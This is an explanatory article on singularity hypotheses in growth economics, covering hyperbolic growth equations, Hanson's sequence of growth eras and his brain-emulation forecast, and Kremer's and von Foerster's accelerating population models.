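# Singularity hypotheses in economics: models of a sudden, rapid and uneven rise in growth

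## What economists mean by a singularity

In growth economics, a singularity is a departure from the earlier trend so large that the trend is no longer useful for forecasting. Some economists and futurists expect machine intelligence to cause one. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that machines with human-level intelligence or better could produce "an overwhelming departure from prior trends, with uneven and dizzyingly rapid change thereafter".

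The phrase combines three claims: growth leaves its trend, it does so fast, and the change does not affect everyone and everything equally. Hanson does not define "uneven" there, but further on he describes a case in which machines take over every human task, most people can no longer live on their wages, and the owners of land and of machine-making businesses grow rich about as fast as the economy expands. He also says only that the rise "could" happen. He opens the published article by expecting a break "more dramatic than" the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he wrote on his blog that this was a bit too bold. In his last draft, the economy "may" follow a break "just as dramatic as" those two.

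The word is older and has never had a single meaning. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, traces it to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled John von Neumann talking about ever faster technical progress and "some essential Singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In 2011, *models of singularity extended abstract* listed at least six senses, including accelerating change, machines that improve themselves, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict anything.

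Economists use "singularity" in two main senses. The first is a break in trend. Hanson uses the word this way, forecasting that growth will jump from one steady rate to a much faster one, though nothing in his forecast becomes infinite. Nordhaus also uses it for a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply. The second sense comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a finite value, as 1/x does at zero. Economists call it a finite-time singularity when the solution to a growth equation rises without limit before a definite date. This is a property of the equation, not necessarily of the real economy. The two senses are easily confused, but a forecaster can expect a break in trend and still think infinite growth absurd. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, observed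 that Nordhaus's tests do not distinguish between them.

### Growth rates, doubling times and the growth equation

Output, usually written Y, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for changes in prices. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises per year, and its doubling time is the time it takes to double. If the growth rate stays constant, every doubling takes equally long, and the growth is exponential. Output doubles in about 23 years at a steady 3% a year, and in a little over two and a half years at 30%.

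Nothing in economic theory requires the rate to stay constant. A simple equation covers the main alternatives:

dY/dt = kY^r

Here dY/dt is the increase in output per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and the exponent r measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its own expansion. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, kY^(r−1). If r equals one, the growth rate does not depend on the size of the economy, and growth is exponential. If r is below one, the growth rate falls as the economy gets larger. Output still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above one, the growth rate rises as a power of output. This is hyperbolic growth, and it always ends in a finite-time singularity.

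If g is the initial growth rate, the curve reaches infinity after 1/((r−1)g) years. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derive the same formula in slightly different notation, as does Kendiukhov.

A worked example shows where the formula comes from. If an economy starts at 3% growth and r is 2, its growth rate is proportional to output. The growth rate therefore rises as the economy grows, and the first doubling takes about 17 years instead of the 23 it would take at a constant 3%. The economy is then twice as large and grows at 6%, so the next doubling takes half as long, a little over 8 years. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, so the third takes about 4 years and the tenth would take 12 days. Because these times (16.7 + 8.3 + 4.2 and so on) add up to only 33.3 years, an infinite number of doublings fits into about 33 years.

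The table gives the same calculation for other values of r, always starting from 3% growth.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 years | 67 years | a straight line |
| 0.5 | 28 years | 39 years | ever slower in percentage terms |
| 1 | 23 years | 23 years | exponential |
| 1.5 | 20 years | 14 years | infinite after 67 years |
| 2 | 17 years | 8 years | infinite after 33 years |

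Economists often call exponential growth a knife-edge case because it requires r to be exactly 1. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) surveyed such models and concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. This is right about the eventual shape of the curve but leaves out the timing. With the same 3% starting growth rate, the blow-up is 333 years away if r is 1.1 and more than three thousand years away if r is 1.01. An estimate of r slightly above 1 therefore supports a singularity in the mathematical sense but provides almost no evidence about growth this century.

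The starting rate matters just as much. Kendiukhov applied the equation to machine intelligence, using processor performance as a rough measure and assuming that it doubles every 18 months. With r at 2 from the moment machines match their human designers, the curve reaches infinity 2.16 years later. He offered this as an illustration, and the wait is short almost entirely because he started from such a fast trend. World output grows less than a tenth as fast.

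The feedback can also take forms other than a power law. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that some other forms give growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Aghion and colleagues call this kind of growth a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate increases without bound but is finite at every moment. In their "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

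"Explosive growth" is a looser label. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as growth of world output above 30% a year, while *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines it as growth ten times faster than today's. Other authors use the label for any growth whose rate keeps rising without limit. An economy can meet one of these definitions but not another. In the example with r at 2, the growth rate rises without limit from the first year but passes Davidson's threshold only in year 30. An economy that jumped to a steady 40% a year would meet Davidson's definition even though its growth rate was no longer rising.

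### The parts of a growth model

The exponent r summarizes whether a larger economy grows faster or slower, but does not explain why. To explain it, economists build models from smaller parts, three of which recur in nearly every argument about a singularity.

Economists model production as combining capital and labour. A bakery, for example, turns ovens and bakers' hours into bread. Economists usually assume that doubling both inputs doubles the bread, while doubling only the ovens adds less, because the same bakers must tend twice as many. If the bakery has $300,000 left after paying for flour and power, and $200,000 of that goes to wages, its labour share is two-thirds. The remaining third is the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital. Whole economies look roughly similar. Hanson put direct wages at about two-thirds of income in rich countries.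 In a standard textbook model with a capital share of one-third, doubling the economy's capital without adding workers raises output by only 26%.

Ovens also differ from bakers in that a bakery can spend part of this year's revenue on more of them. This makes ovens an accumulable input, meaning that output can buy more of them and having more of them raises output. A modern economy cannot turn revenue into additional adults in the same way. Davidson argues that economies once could, since for most of the last 10,000 years rising output also raised the number of people. Whether a model can produce runaway growth depends heavily on which of its inputs are accumulable. Human-level AI interests growth economists largely because it might make labour accumulable, since a bakery could buy machines that do a baker's work.

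Methods of production also improve, so growth models include a separate account of how people make new ideas. An idea such as a bread recipe differs from an oven because every bakery in the world can use the same recipe at once, while only one can use a given oven. Economists call such goods nonrival, and as Aghion and colleagues note, following the economist Paul Romer, this gives the economy as a whole increasing returns. If bakeries double their ovens and bakers, they double their bread, and if a better recipe also doubles what each oven and baker can produce, they quadruple it. This is the main way r can rise above one.

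There is a force on the other side. In the version that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, which Ord sets out, the stock of ideas A grows according to

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The term β is positive because the easy ideas go first and later ones are harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, technology in this model still advances, but at a falling percentage rate. It can keep up exponential growth only if the research effort itself keeps growing.

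Optimists and sceptics disagree most about the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines σ as the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because nobody buys extra left shoes however cheap they become.

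Most pairs of goods lie between that and perfect interchangeability. When σ is below one, the good that becomes abundant takes a smaller share of spending. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which took a larger share of people's incomes when it was scarce. When σ is above one, the abundant good takes a larger share, as factory goods did when they displaced handmade ones. The same holds for inputs. When σ between machines and workers is below one, output requires both, so a shortage of workers limits how much extra machines can add.

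Suppose an economy starts with equal amounts of capital and labour, each earning half of all income, and then multiplies its capital by one hundred with no new workers. If σ is 0.5, the standard formula is Y = 1/(1/K + 1/L), and output does not quite double. Adding still more capital hardly helps, because output can never exceed twice its original level. The capital share drops from 50% to about 1%. If σ is exactly one, output rises tenfold and the capital share stays at half. If σ is 2, the formula becomes Y = (√K + √L)², output rises about thirtyfold, and capital takes 91% of income. The value of σ therefore determines both how much output grows and whether most of the income goes to workers or to the owners of capital. Nordhaus calls substitutability between information and conventional inputs the key question for the singularity hypothesis.

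### Reading a curve that goes to infinity

Most modellers neither take a finite-time singularity literally nor treat it as a refutation of the model that contains it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes infinite output as physically impossible but a strong acceleration as possible. Ord is not sure that anyone working on such models believes the infinity will happen. Even Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the word "singularity", thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge.

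The usual interpretation is that the equation stops applying before the blow-up date. Ord compares this with exponential growth, which often describes the early part of a process very well until some limit flattens the curve into an S. Physicists similarly treat a singularity in their equations as a sign of where unmodelled behaviour must begin. Kendiukhov quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard a singularity as an idealisation that signals a coming change of regime.

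This defence is reasonable, but the equation doesn't show how much of the curve to discard. Dropping only the last three years, which contain nearly all the absurdities, still leaves a forecast far outside experience. In the example with r at 2, output is ten times its starting level after 30 years, against about two and a half times under steady 3% growth. But the limit might bind in year 10 rather than year 32, and then the hyperbola would have been a poor guide almost from the start. The blow-up date is therefore weak evidence about when anything will happen. The models are useful instead for showing the conditions under which growth accelerates at all.

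Economists and futurists hold four main views about those conditions. Hanson sees history as a series of long eras of steady growth, separated by sudden jumps in the growth rate, and thinks another jump may be coming. David Roodman, whose work Open Philanthropy describes, fitted a single accelerating curve to 12,000 years of data. If the curve continues, the world economy will grow ever faster. Models of automation produce explosive growth once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks, because labour then becomes an input that can be accumulated. Others expect growth to speed up slowly or stay on trend, because some essential tasks improve slowly and limit total output however fast the others advance.

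## The view that history is a series of growth eras

In his essay for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson divides the human past into three eras of exponential growth. For about two million years people lived by hunting and gathering, and their numbers doubled roughly every 250,000 years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and farming populations doubled about every 900 years. With industry, world output came to double about every 15 years. The switch to farming made growth some 250 times faster, and the switch to industry about 60 times faster. Farming took over within a few thousand years and industry within a few centuries, in each case much less time than the old economy needed to double once.

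On this view, the growth rate is constant within each era. In the equation dY/dt = kY^r, the exponent r stays at 1, and the constant k jumps when one era gives way to the next. Hanson thinks growth is steady because the economy has so many parts. A better gearbox improves a tractor only a little, and the world economy has far more parts than a tractor, so even famous innovations such as writing or computers do not change the growth rate. Growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, but it speeds up as a larger economy explores more ideas. The growth rate stays constant only if these two effects cancel out, which Hanson infers from the data but does not derive.

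### Fitting two million years of output

Hanson made the statistical case for the eras in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised through 2000). He used 54 estimates of world product since two million BC, most of them from the economic historian Bradford DeLong. Direct estimates of output go back only a century or two, so DeLong inferred earlier output from population, using a simple relation between population growth and income per head.

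For the hunting era, Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people in two million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. With roughly four million people at the start of farming, these imply that the population doubled every 220,000 years in the first stretch and every 250,000 in the second. The similarity of these rates depends on the date assigned to the middle estimate, which applied to any time between one million and 500,000 BC. Hanson chose the midpoint. At either end of that range, one stretch would have grown more than one and a half times as fast as the other, so the evidence for a constant rate in this era, the longest, is weak.

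Hanson first fitted the series with a sum of exponentials. In this model, each new economy starts tiny inside the old one, grows at its own fixed rate and takes over once it is larger. He needed four terms for a good fit, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year term, which dominates from 1730 to 1903, does not match any era he could identify, and seems only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

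He therefore tried a formula in which neighbouring eras can interact:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old economy and y that of the new one. If a is 1, total output is their sum. If a is large, the total is close to whichever is larger, so growth switches abruptly from the old rate to the new one. If a is close to zero, the old and new growth rates blend for a long time. The earlier example of capital and labour with σ equal to 2 has this form, with a equal to one-half. The table below gives the fitted values. Its first row describes the size of the largest animal brains, which Hanson added for comparison. Each speed-up is one doubling time divided by the next.

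| Era | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up | Doublings while dominant | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

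Hanson offers a historical explanation for the two exponents. Farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, so farming replaced hunting abruptly. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming. That transition has therefore been slow and is still going on. In this fit, industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years, but the observed doubling time is 15 years because the economy is about halfway between the two eras.

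He tentatively suggests that science was the new sector growing inside the old economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Most fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Very rarely, in his account, one changes the economy so deeply that total growth speeds up to match its own.

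Hanson's measure of average error is 1.7% for the interacting formula, 1.8% for the plain sum and 10% for a single hyperbola. He also refitted both of his models to data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with actual growth over the next century. World product rose 37-fold, while the plain sum forecast a 35-fold rise and the interacting formula, which he prefers, forecast only a 22-fold rise.

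Another problem is that a 6.3-year doubling time means growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached. Under the fitted formula, growth should have risen from about 3.7% a year in 1950 to about 5% in 2003, but Hanson himself wrote in IEEE Spectrum that growth was fairly steady over those years, with little sign of recent acceleration.

### How 15 years became a week

In his IEEE Spectrum forecast, Hanson assumes that the next switch will resemble the last two. Growth would then speed up 60- to 250-fold, and the world economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". That range does not follow from the 15-year doubling time he gives in the same passage, which would shrink to about three weeks at 250-fold and three months at 60-fold.

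Hanson probably started from the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years. Dividing that by 250 gives 9 days and by 60 gives 38 days, which matches the published range. His date for the next transition fits this explanation. If the industrial era lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, six remained in 2008. At 15 years each, they would end in about 2098, but Hanson gives 2075, so he must have expected doubling times to shorten.

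If this is right, the range mixes two measurements. The 60-fold figure compares farming's doubling time with the observed 15 years, but the step from farming to 6.3 years is about 140-fold. Using 15 years throughout gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months, while using 6.3 years gives 9 to 16 days, close to the 1.3 to 2.3 weeks that Hanson reported in the paper.

The choice of formula matters far more than this slip. In the plain sum, the economy moves from farming to industry in two smaller steps, and repeating one of the earlier steps would give a next doubling time of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The two models have the same number of free parameters, and their total squared errors differ by less than a tenth. Models that fit the same history almost equally well therefore allow a next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to about four years.

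The dates vary just as widely. Hanson assumed that the industrial era would produce about as much growth as one of the earlier eras. The plain sum then puts the next switch at 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on the era he used for comparison, and the interacting formula gives 1976, 1996 or 2072. Some of these years had already passed when he wrote, so he remarks that a transition seems overdue. If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, allowing for the faster starting pace, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

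### Machines that flood the landscape of tasks

Curve-fitting cannot identify what would cause a fourth era, so Hanson, writing in IEEE Spectrum, looks for the cause by elimination. Mining, energy, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of a rich economy, so even a very large advance in one of them would have little effect on total output. Radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing capital, which he put at under 10% of American output. Human labour is the exception because producing nearly anything requires it.

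He pictures all tasks as a landscape. Tasks that people do best, such as gourmet cooking, are on the high ground, and tasks that machines do best are below the waterline. People and machines are equally good at tasks on the shore. As machines get cheaper or smarter, the water rises and they take over more tasks. This also makes the tasks still above water more valuable, because most tasks complement one another. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, saddle makers lost income, but car designers and machinists earned more.

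So far machines have taken over tasks gradually, and workers have gained more than they have lost. Growth would jump if a small further advance made machines competitive with people at a vast number of tasks at once. Hanson expected this to happen if the cheapest smart machines were brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, built from detailed scans. An emulation would be about as good as a person at most mental tasks, so it would become competitive in most of them at about the same time. The suddenness of the change depends on this similarity to people, and machines with a less human mix of strengths might take over tasks gradually.

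Faster growth would then have three sources, none of which requires machines to become smarter than people. The most direct is that factories could produce workers far faster than families can raise them and schools can train them, which Hanson thought could double or quadruple the growth rate. The second is that the cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing, which has long dropped much faster than the economy has grown. Building the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, but its first copy might cost only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. The third is feedback, since a faster-growing economy would buy more computers and spend more on improving them.

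The mechanism implies a smaller acceleration than the extrapolation does. Quadrupling today's growth rate would cut the doubling time from 15 years to just under four. Computer hardware had been doubling in performance every one to two years. Even at that pace, the economy would be far from doubling every week. In Hanson's formal model of machine intelligence, as quoted by a reader in the comments on one of his blog posts, output grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. That is ten times the normal rate, well short of the 60- to 250-fold jump. The remaining acceleration would have to come from the feedback, which Hanson did not quantify in the essay.

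He later gave a more direct reason to expect monthly doubling. In the blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he wrote that factories today can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but extra machines are of little use without extra workers. If factories could also make substitutes for nearly all workers, output would rise in proportion to capital, and the whole economy could grow at something like a factory's pace. Economists call this an AK model. It fits his reading of history because it produces a new exponential era, with r still at 1. The weak step is assuming that everything else, including mines, power lines and building permits, can keep up with the factories.

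### His 1998 model of investment

Hanson (1998) had raised this problem of bottlenecks himself ten years before the essay, in *Is a singularity just around the corner*, which asked what it would take for a new technology to make the economy grow as fast as computing power. His answer depended on the supply of and demand for capital. Technology determines which investment projects are available, and people's patience determines how much they will save to fund them.

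The model treats skills as a kind of capital. With ordinary aversion to risk, its main equation is

T = (p − n) / (i − s)

where T is the total yearly return on the worst project that anyone still funds, p the rate at which people discount the future, n population growth, i the fraction of a project's return that the investor keeps, and s the fraction of all capital devoted to making more capital. Total growth is s times T.

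Hanson's figures for 1995 were 3% for p, 1.4% for n and 34% for s, and he somewhat arbitrarily set i at 50%. These values give a return of 10% and growth of 3.4% a year. If s rises to 45%, the return rises to 32% and growth to about 14%. At 49%, the return is 160% and growth is 78%. Growth rises without limit as s approaches i because the denominator approaches zero. In the slow mode, better technology mostly raises saving and barely changes returns, but in the fast mode saving can hardly rise, so returns rise instead.

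A single invention is unlikely to push the economy into the fast mode. It would have to raise the return on the worst project that anyone funds, and so improve almost every kind of capital. Making electricity almost free to generate would not do this, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. Raising the return on only the best projects would not help either. Investors would race to be first, starting each project as soon as it promised a normal return, and this would eliminate the excess return. Investments would also have to benefit people other than the investors on balance. Hanson concluded that the slow accumulation of all new technologies might bring the fast mode around 2150, if saving kept rising as it had since 1750.

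Hanson's 2008 essay partly answers this earlier argument. Machines that replace labour are about as broad an innovation as one can imagine, so they come closer than any other technology to meeting the condition he set in 1998. But he did not return to savings or the other bottlenecks, which had been his reasons for expecting slow change.

### Wages, owners and copied minds

Most of what Hanson means by "uneven" follows from which tasks machines take over. In his IEEE Spectrum account, wages could rise for any work that humans still did, for instance because some rich people still wanted human waiters and entertainers. The collapse of wages described earlier would come only if machines took over every task. In either case, labour would no longer earn most income. Owners of real estate and of machine businesses would collect the gains, and interest rates would soar. Hanson thought that even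 a small part of the owners' wealth would let humans live comfortably, but people with no savings or property would have no such wealth to draw on.

Most of the machines would be poor. Their population would grow even faster than output, so wealth per machine would fall, and competition would drive their pay down to the cost of a tiny body, some electricity and a network connection. Hanson repeated this prediction on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, along with the prediction that the economy would double about once a month. Both the low wages and the fast growth would result from employers being able to copy workers as fast as they needed them.

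Copying would also be extremely unequal. Scanning a brain would be expensive, so investors would choose a few people likely to be flexible, cooperative and productive, and copy the best performers. Hanson imagined trillions of copies of each of a few docile minds. He also expected cities where a single skyscraper houses billions of emulations with millimetre-high bodies, at rents most humans could not afford. These details assume that emulation is the first route to human-level machines, and they are much more speculative than the argument about wages.

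Hanson was less worried that one group would pull decisively ahead. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), he argued that innovators had usually gained a significant advantage but not a decisive one, because others copied or complemented their work fairly quickly. Europe led the Industrial Revolution but needed to trade with the rest of the world, so its methods spread.

### Two transitions as evidence

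The forecast rests on very few cases. Holtz, a critic, asked how confidently anyone could extrapolate a trend "with only 2 prior data points", and doubted that the transitions had enough in common to follow one law. Counting the growth of animal brains as an era adds a third jump, but growth in that era is measured by brain size, while growth in the others is measured by population or output. Hanson also chose the eras after seeing the data, so the pattern across them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

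In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Hanson compares the arrival of machine intelligence with farming and industry, but someone else could compare it with the origin of life and reach a very different forecast. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" and preferred to reason about causes. Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* argues that growth eras come from feedback loops, such as machines that make machines, so the speed of a new era should depend on its own loop and need not follow from the size of earlier jumps.

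Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that his own case had "consisted of a lot more than just projecting a new growth jump". This is fair, because the landscape of tasks is a causal argument that does not depend on the three eras. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he also used the small number of transitions in his own argument. People can imagine millions of feedback loops, but at most five have ever caused a huge jump in growth, so anyone who proposes another, such as machines that improve their own intelligence, needs strong additional reasons. He thinks factory-made labour has such support because standard growth theory already implies the jump.

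Growth has jumped by a large factor at least twice, so a long period of steady growth does not rule out another jump. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, finds no very strong reason to expect the eras to follow a regular pattern, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. Hanson was often about as cautious. In the December 2000 abstract, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days, and the opening of the 2008 essay was bolder than his own draft.

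Hanson's estimates have changed considerably. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected that the next era might begin within 50 years, with output doubling in anywhere from one month to four years. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he estimated that the transition would start within the next few centuries and take about a decade, after which output would double every few months or faster. The date now depends mostly on when machines can replace human workers, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

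## The view that history is one accelerating curve

Hanson's account needs a separate cause for each jump in the growth rate. The same long record can also be read as one continuous acceleration, in which the human economy grows faster as it gets larger. In the equation dY/dt = kY^r, where Y is output, this means that k is constant and r stays above 1. The best-known early version of this curve described population rather than output.

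In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a formula in Science for the number of people in the world. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They had gathered 24 population estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958, and their best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, population doubles each time half of the remaining years have gone by. In the growth equation this corresponds to an r of about 2. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve, and the authors put a margin of five and a half years on the date. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted it to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

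Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they get larger, because the animals compete for food. The three authors argued that people can communicate and join forces against nature, so larger numbers might help them. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. He and his co-authors proposed holding the population at a chosen level, which at the time would have required cutting the birth rate by about half.

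The table compares the formula with population counts used in two later papers on the same curve, *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) and *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The last row uses a rounded present-day figure.

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
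| October 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6.0 billion |
| Early October 2026 | about 1,700 billion | just over 8 billion |

For more than thirty years, the formula slightly underestimated world population. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. It fell below the prediction within a few years. For five weeks before doomsday, the formula gives about 200 times the actual population.

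### From people to ideas and back to people

Von Foerster's group assumed that population growth rises with population, while Kremer, an economist then at MIT, derived that relationship from assumptions about farming, births and invention.

His economy produces output from people and a fixed amount of land:

Y = Ap^α

Here A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is below one because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per head is Y divided by p, or Ap^(α−1), so it falls when population rises and technology does not.

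Next comes an assumption from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per head is above some level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it. It therefore settles where income equals ȳ, which gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If land's share of output, 1−α, is about one-third, the exponent is 3. A technology that produces 1% more output from the same land and workers will eventually support 3% more people, each no richer than before.

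The last assumption concerns ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, and everybody can use the result. The growth rate of technology is then gp, where g is research productivity per person. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, its own growth rate is gp/(1−α), and the yearly increase in population is

dp/dt = [g/(1−α)] p²

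This is the growth equation with r equal to 2. Starting from a population p₀, its solution is

p(t) = 1 / (1/p₀ − gt/(1−α))

The denominator shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, at which point population is infinite. The curve is a hyperbola, nearly the same one von Foerster's group had fitted.

The model still produces a finite-time singularity if each new idea adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, so that every advance matters less than the one before. This is because a growing population supplies ever more inventors. Under this assumption, the population growth rate rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, and the exponent r drops to about 1.67.

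Populous countries have often been poor, but Kremer argues that this doesn't contradict his model, because ideas spread between countries. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it has access to technologies invented by at least as many people, and the skills and institutions to use them. The model therefore makes predictions about the whole world, or about regions with no contact at all, and is of little use for predicting which modern country will be richest.

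### A million years of population growth

If technology advanced independently of population, growth rates would be unrelated to population size. Kremer tested this on 37 intervals between one million BC and 1990. Population growth was about 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.026. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Extrapolated with this coefficient from 3.02 billion people in 1960, population would become infinite in about 2023, a few years from von Foerster's date.

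The estimates from before 200 BC are rough and rest on archaeology, but using only later data gave nearly the same coefficient, 0.54. Giving longer intervals more weight lowered the coefficient only to 0.50, though population then accounted for 62% of the variation. Three other sets of population estimates gave coefficients between 0.50 and 0.82. Some of the acceleration came before the industrial period. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, and by 0.073% a year between AD 1 and 1600.

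A correlation of this kind could also arise if technology drove its own growth and population followed. To match the historical record without any effect from population, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with about the cube of its level. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold. It did not, and Kremer took this as evidence that the number of people matters.

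### Regions that the sea cut off

His other test uses a natural experiment. When the polar ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

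Kremer compared the Old World with the regions that had been cut off from it, as they stood around AD 1500, just after Columbus had restored contact. He also calculated the simple model's predictions, setting the rate of invention so that the model matched the Old World.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
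| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered, while Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the means of making fire. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If land area had no effect on technology, the four regions that stayed inhabited would fall into this order by chance once in 24 times, or once in 120 with Flinders Island included.

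Those odds assume that the regions differed in no other way that mattered, but Kremer mentions differences in land quality and in the date of separation. The model also predicts the regions' ranking better than it predicts the actual numbers. It puts the density of the Americas at about a sixth of the actual figure, and it requires a pace of invention about six times higher than the world population data suggest. Kremer attributes part of the second gap to ideas spreading between regions in the world data. The comparison supports the claim that more people produce more technology, but it has too few cases to establish the exact shape of the curve.

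### Why richer families broke the loop

The simple model assumes that population adjusts immediately to every improvement in technology. But families can have only so many children, while technology in the model advances faster and faster. In the fuller version, Kremer limits how fast population can respond. Technology then improves faster than population can adjust, and income per head starts to rise.

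At low incomes, rising income speeds up population growth because fewer people die. Beyond a certain income, it slows population growth. As wages rise, parents give up more income to spend time raising children, education spreads, and families choose to have fewer children. Demographers call this fall in births the demographic transition. In this model, the acceleration causes its own end, even without famine or war.

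The world's population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). This break from acceleration is also visible in Kremer's own data. His coefficient implies that the 1980 population of 4.45 billion would grow by 2.3% a year, but it grew by only 1.8% a year over the following decade.

After the transition, extra output raised incomes instead of population, so labour stopped being an accumulable input. If population levels off in the simple version of the model, the number of inventors stays fixed and technology grows at a constant percentage rate. The exponent r falls from 2 to 1, and growth becomes exponential instead of hyperbolic. If ideas also get harder to find, growth slows further. Unlike von Foerster's formula, the theory can therefore explain both the acceleration up to the 1960s and the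 steadier growth since then.

### Later dates from population, output and share prices

Population growth had been slowing for three decades when Johansen and Sornette, at an institute of geophysics in Los Angeles, revisited the accelerating curve in 2001. They treated the acceleration much as a physicist treats a material about to crack. They used United Nations population figures from year 0 to 1998, DeLong's estimates of world output over nearly the same period, and six stock market indices, the longest starting in 1790.

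A plain hyperbolic curve, with its end date estimated from the data, gave 2078 for population and about 2067 for the two main American share indices. Adding waves that become shorter as the end date approaches produced a much closer fit to population and moved its date to 2056. The formula was then refitted to eight slightly different versions of the population series to test how much the result depended on individual data points. Seven gave broadly similar results, from which the end date was estimated as 2052, plus or minus 10 years. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave a markedly different result.

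That margin is too narrow. It reflects small changes to the data under one formula, while the choice between the plain curve and the wavy one moves the date by more than 20 years. The wavy formula also had a second solution, in 2079. The paper describes it as remarkable that population and output pointed to about the same date. This is less surprising because DeLong's output estimates combine Kremer's long-run population estimates with later figures for income per head, as What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains, so the two series contain much of the same information for most of the period.

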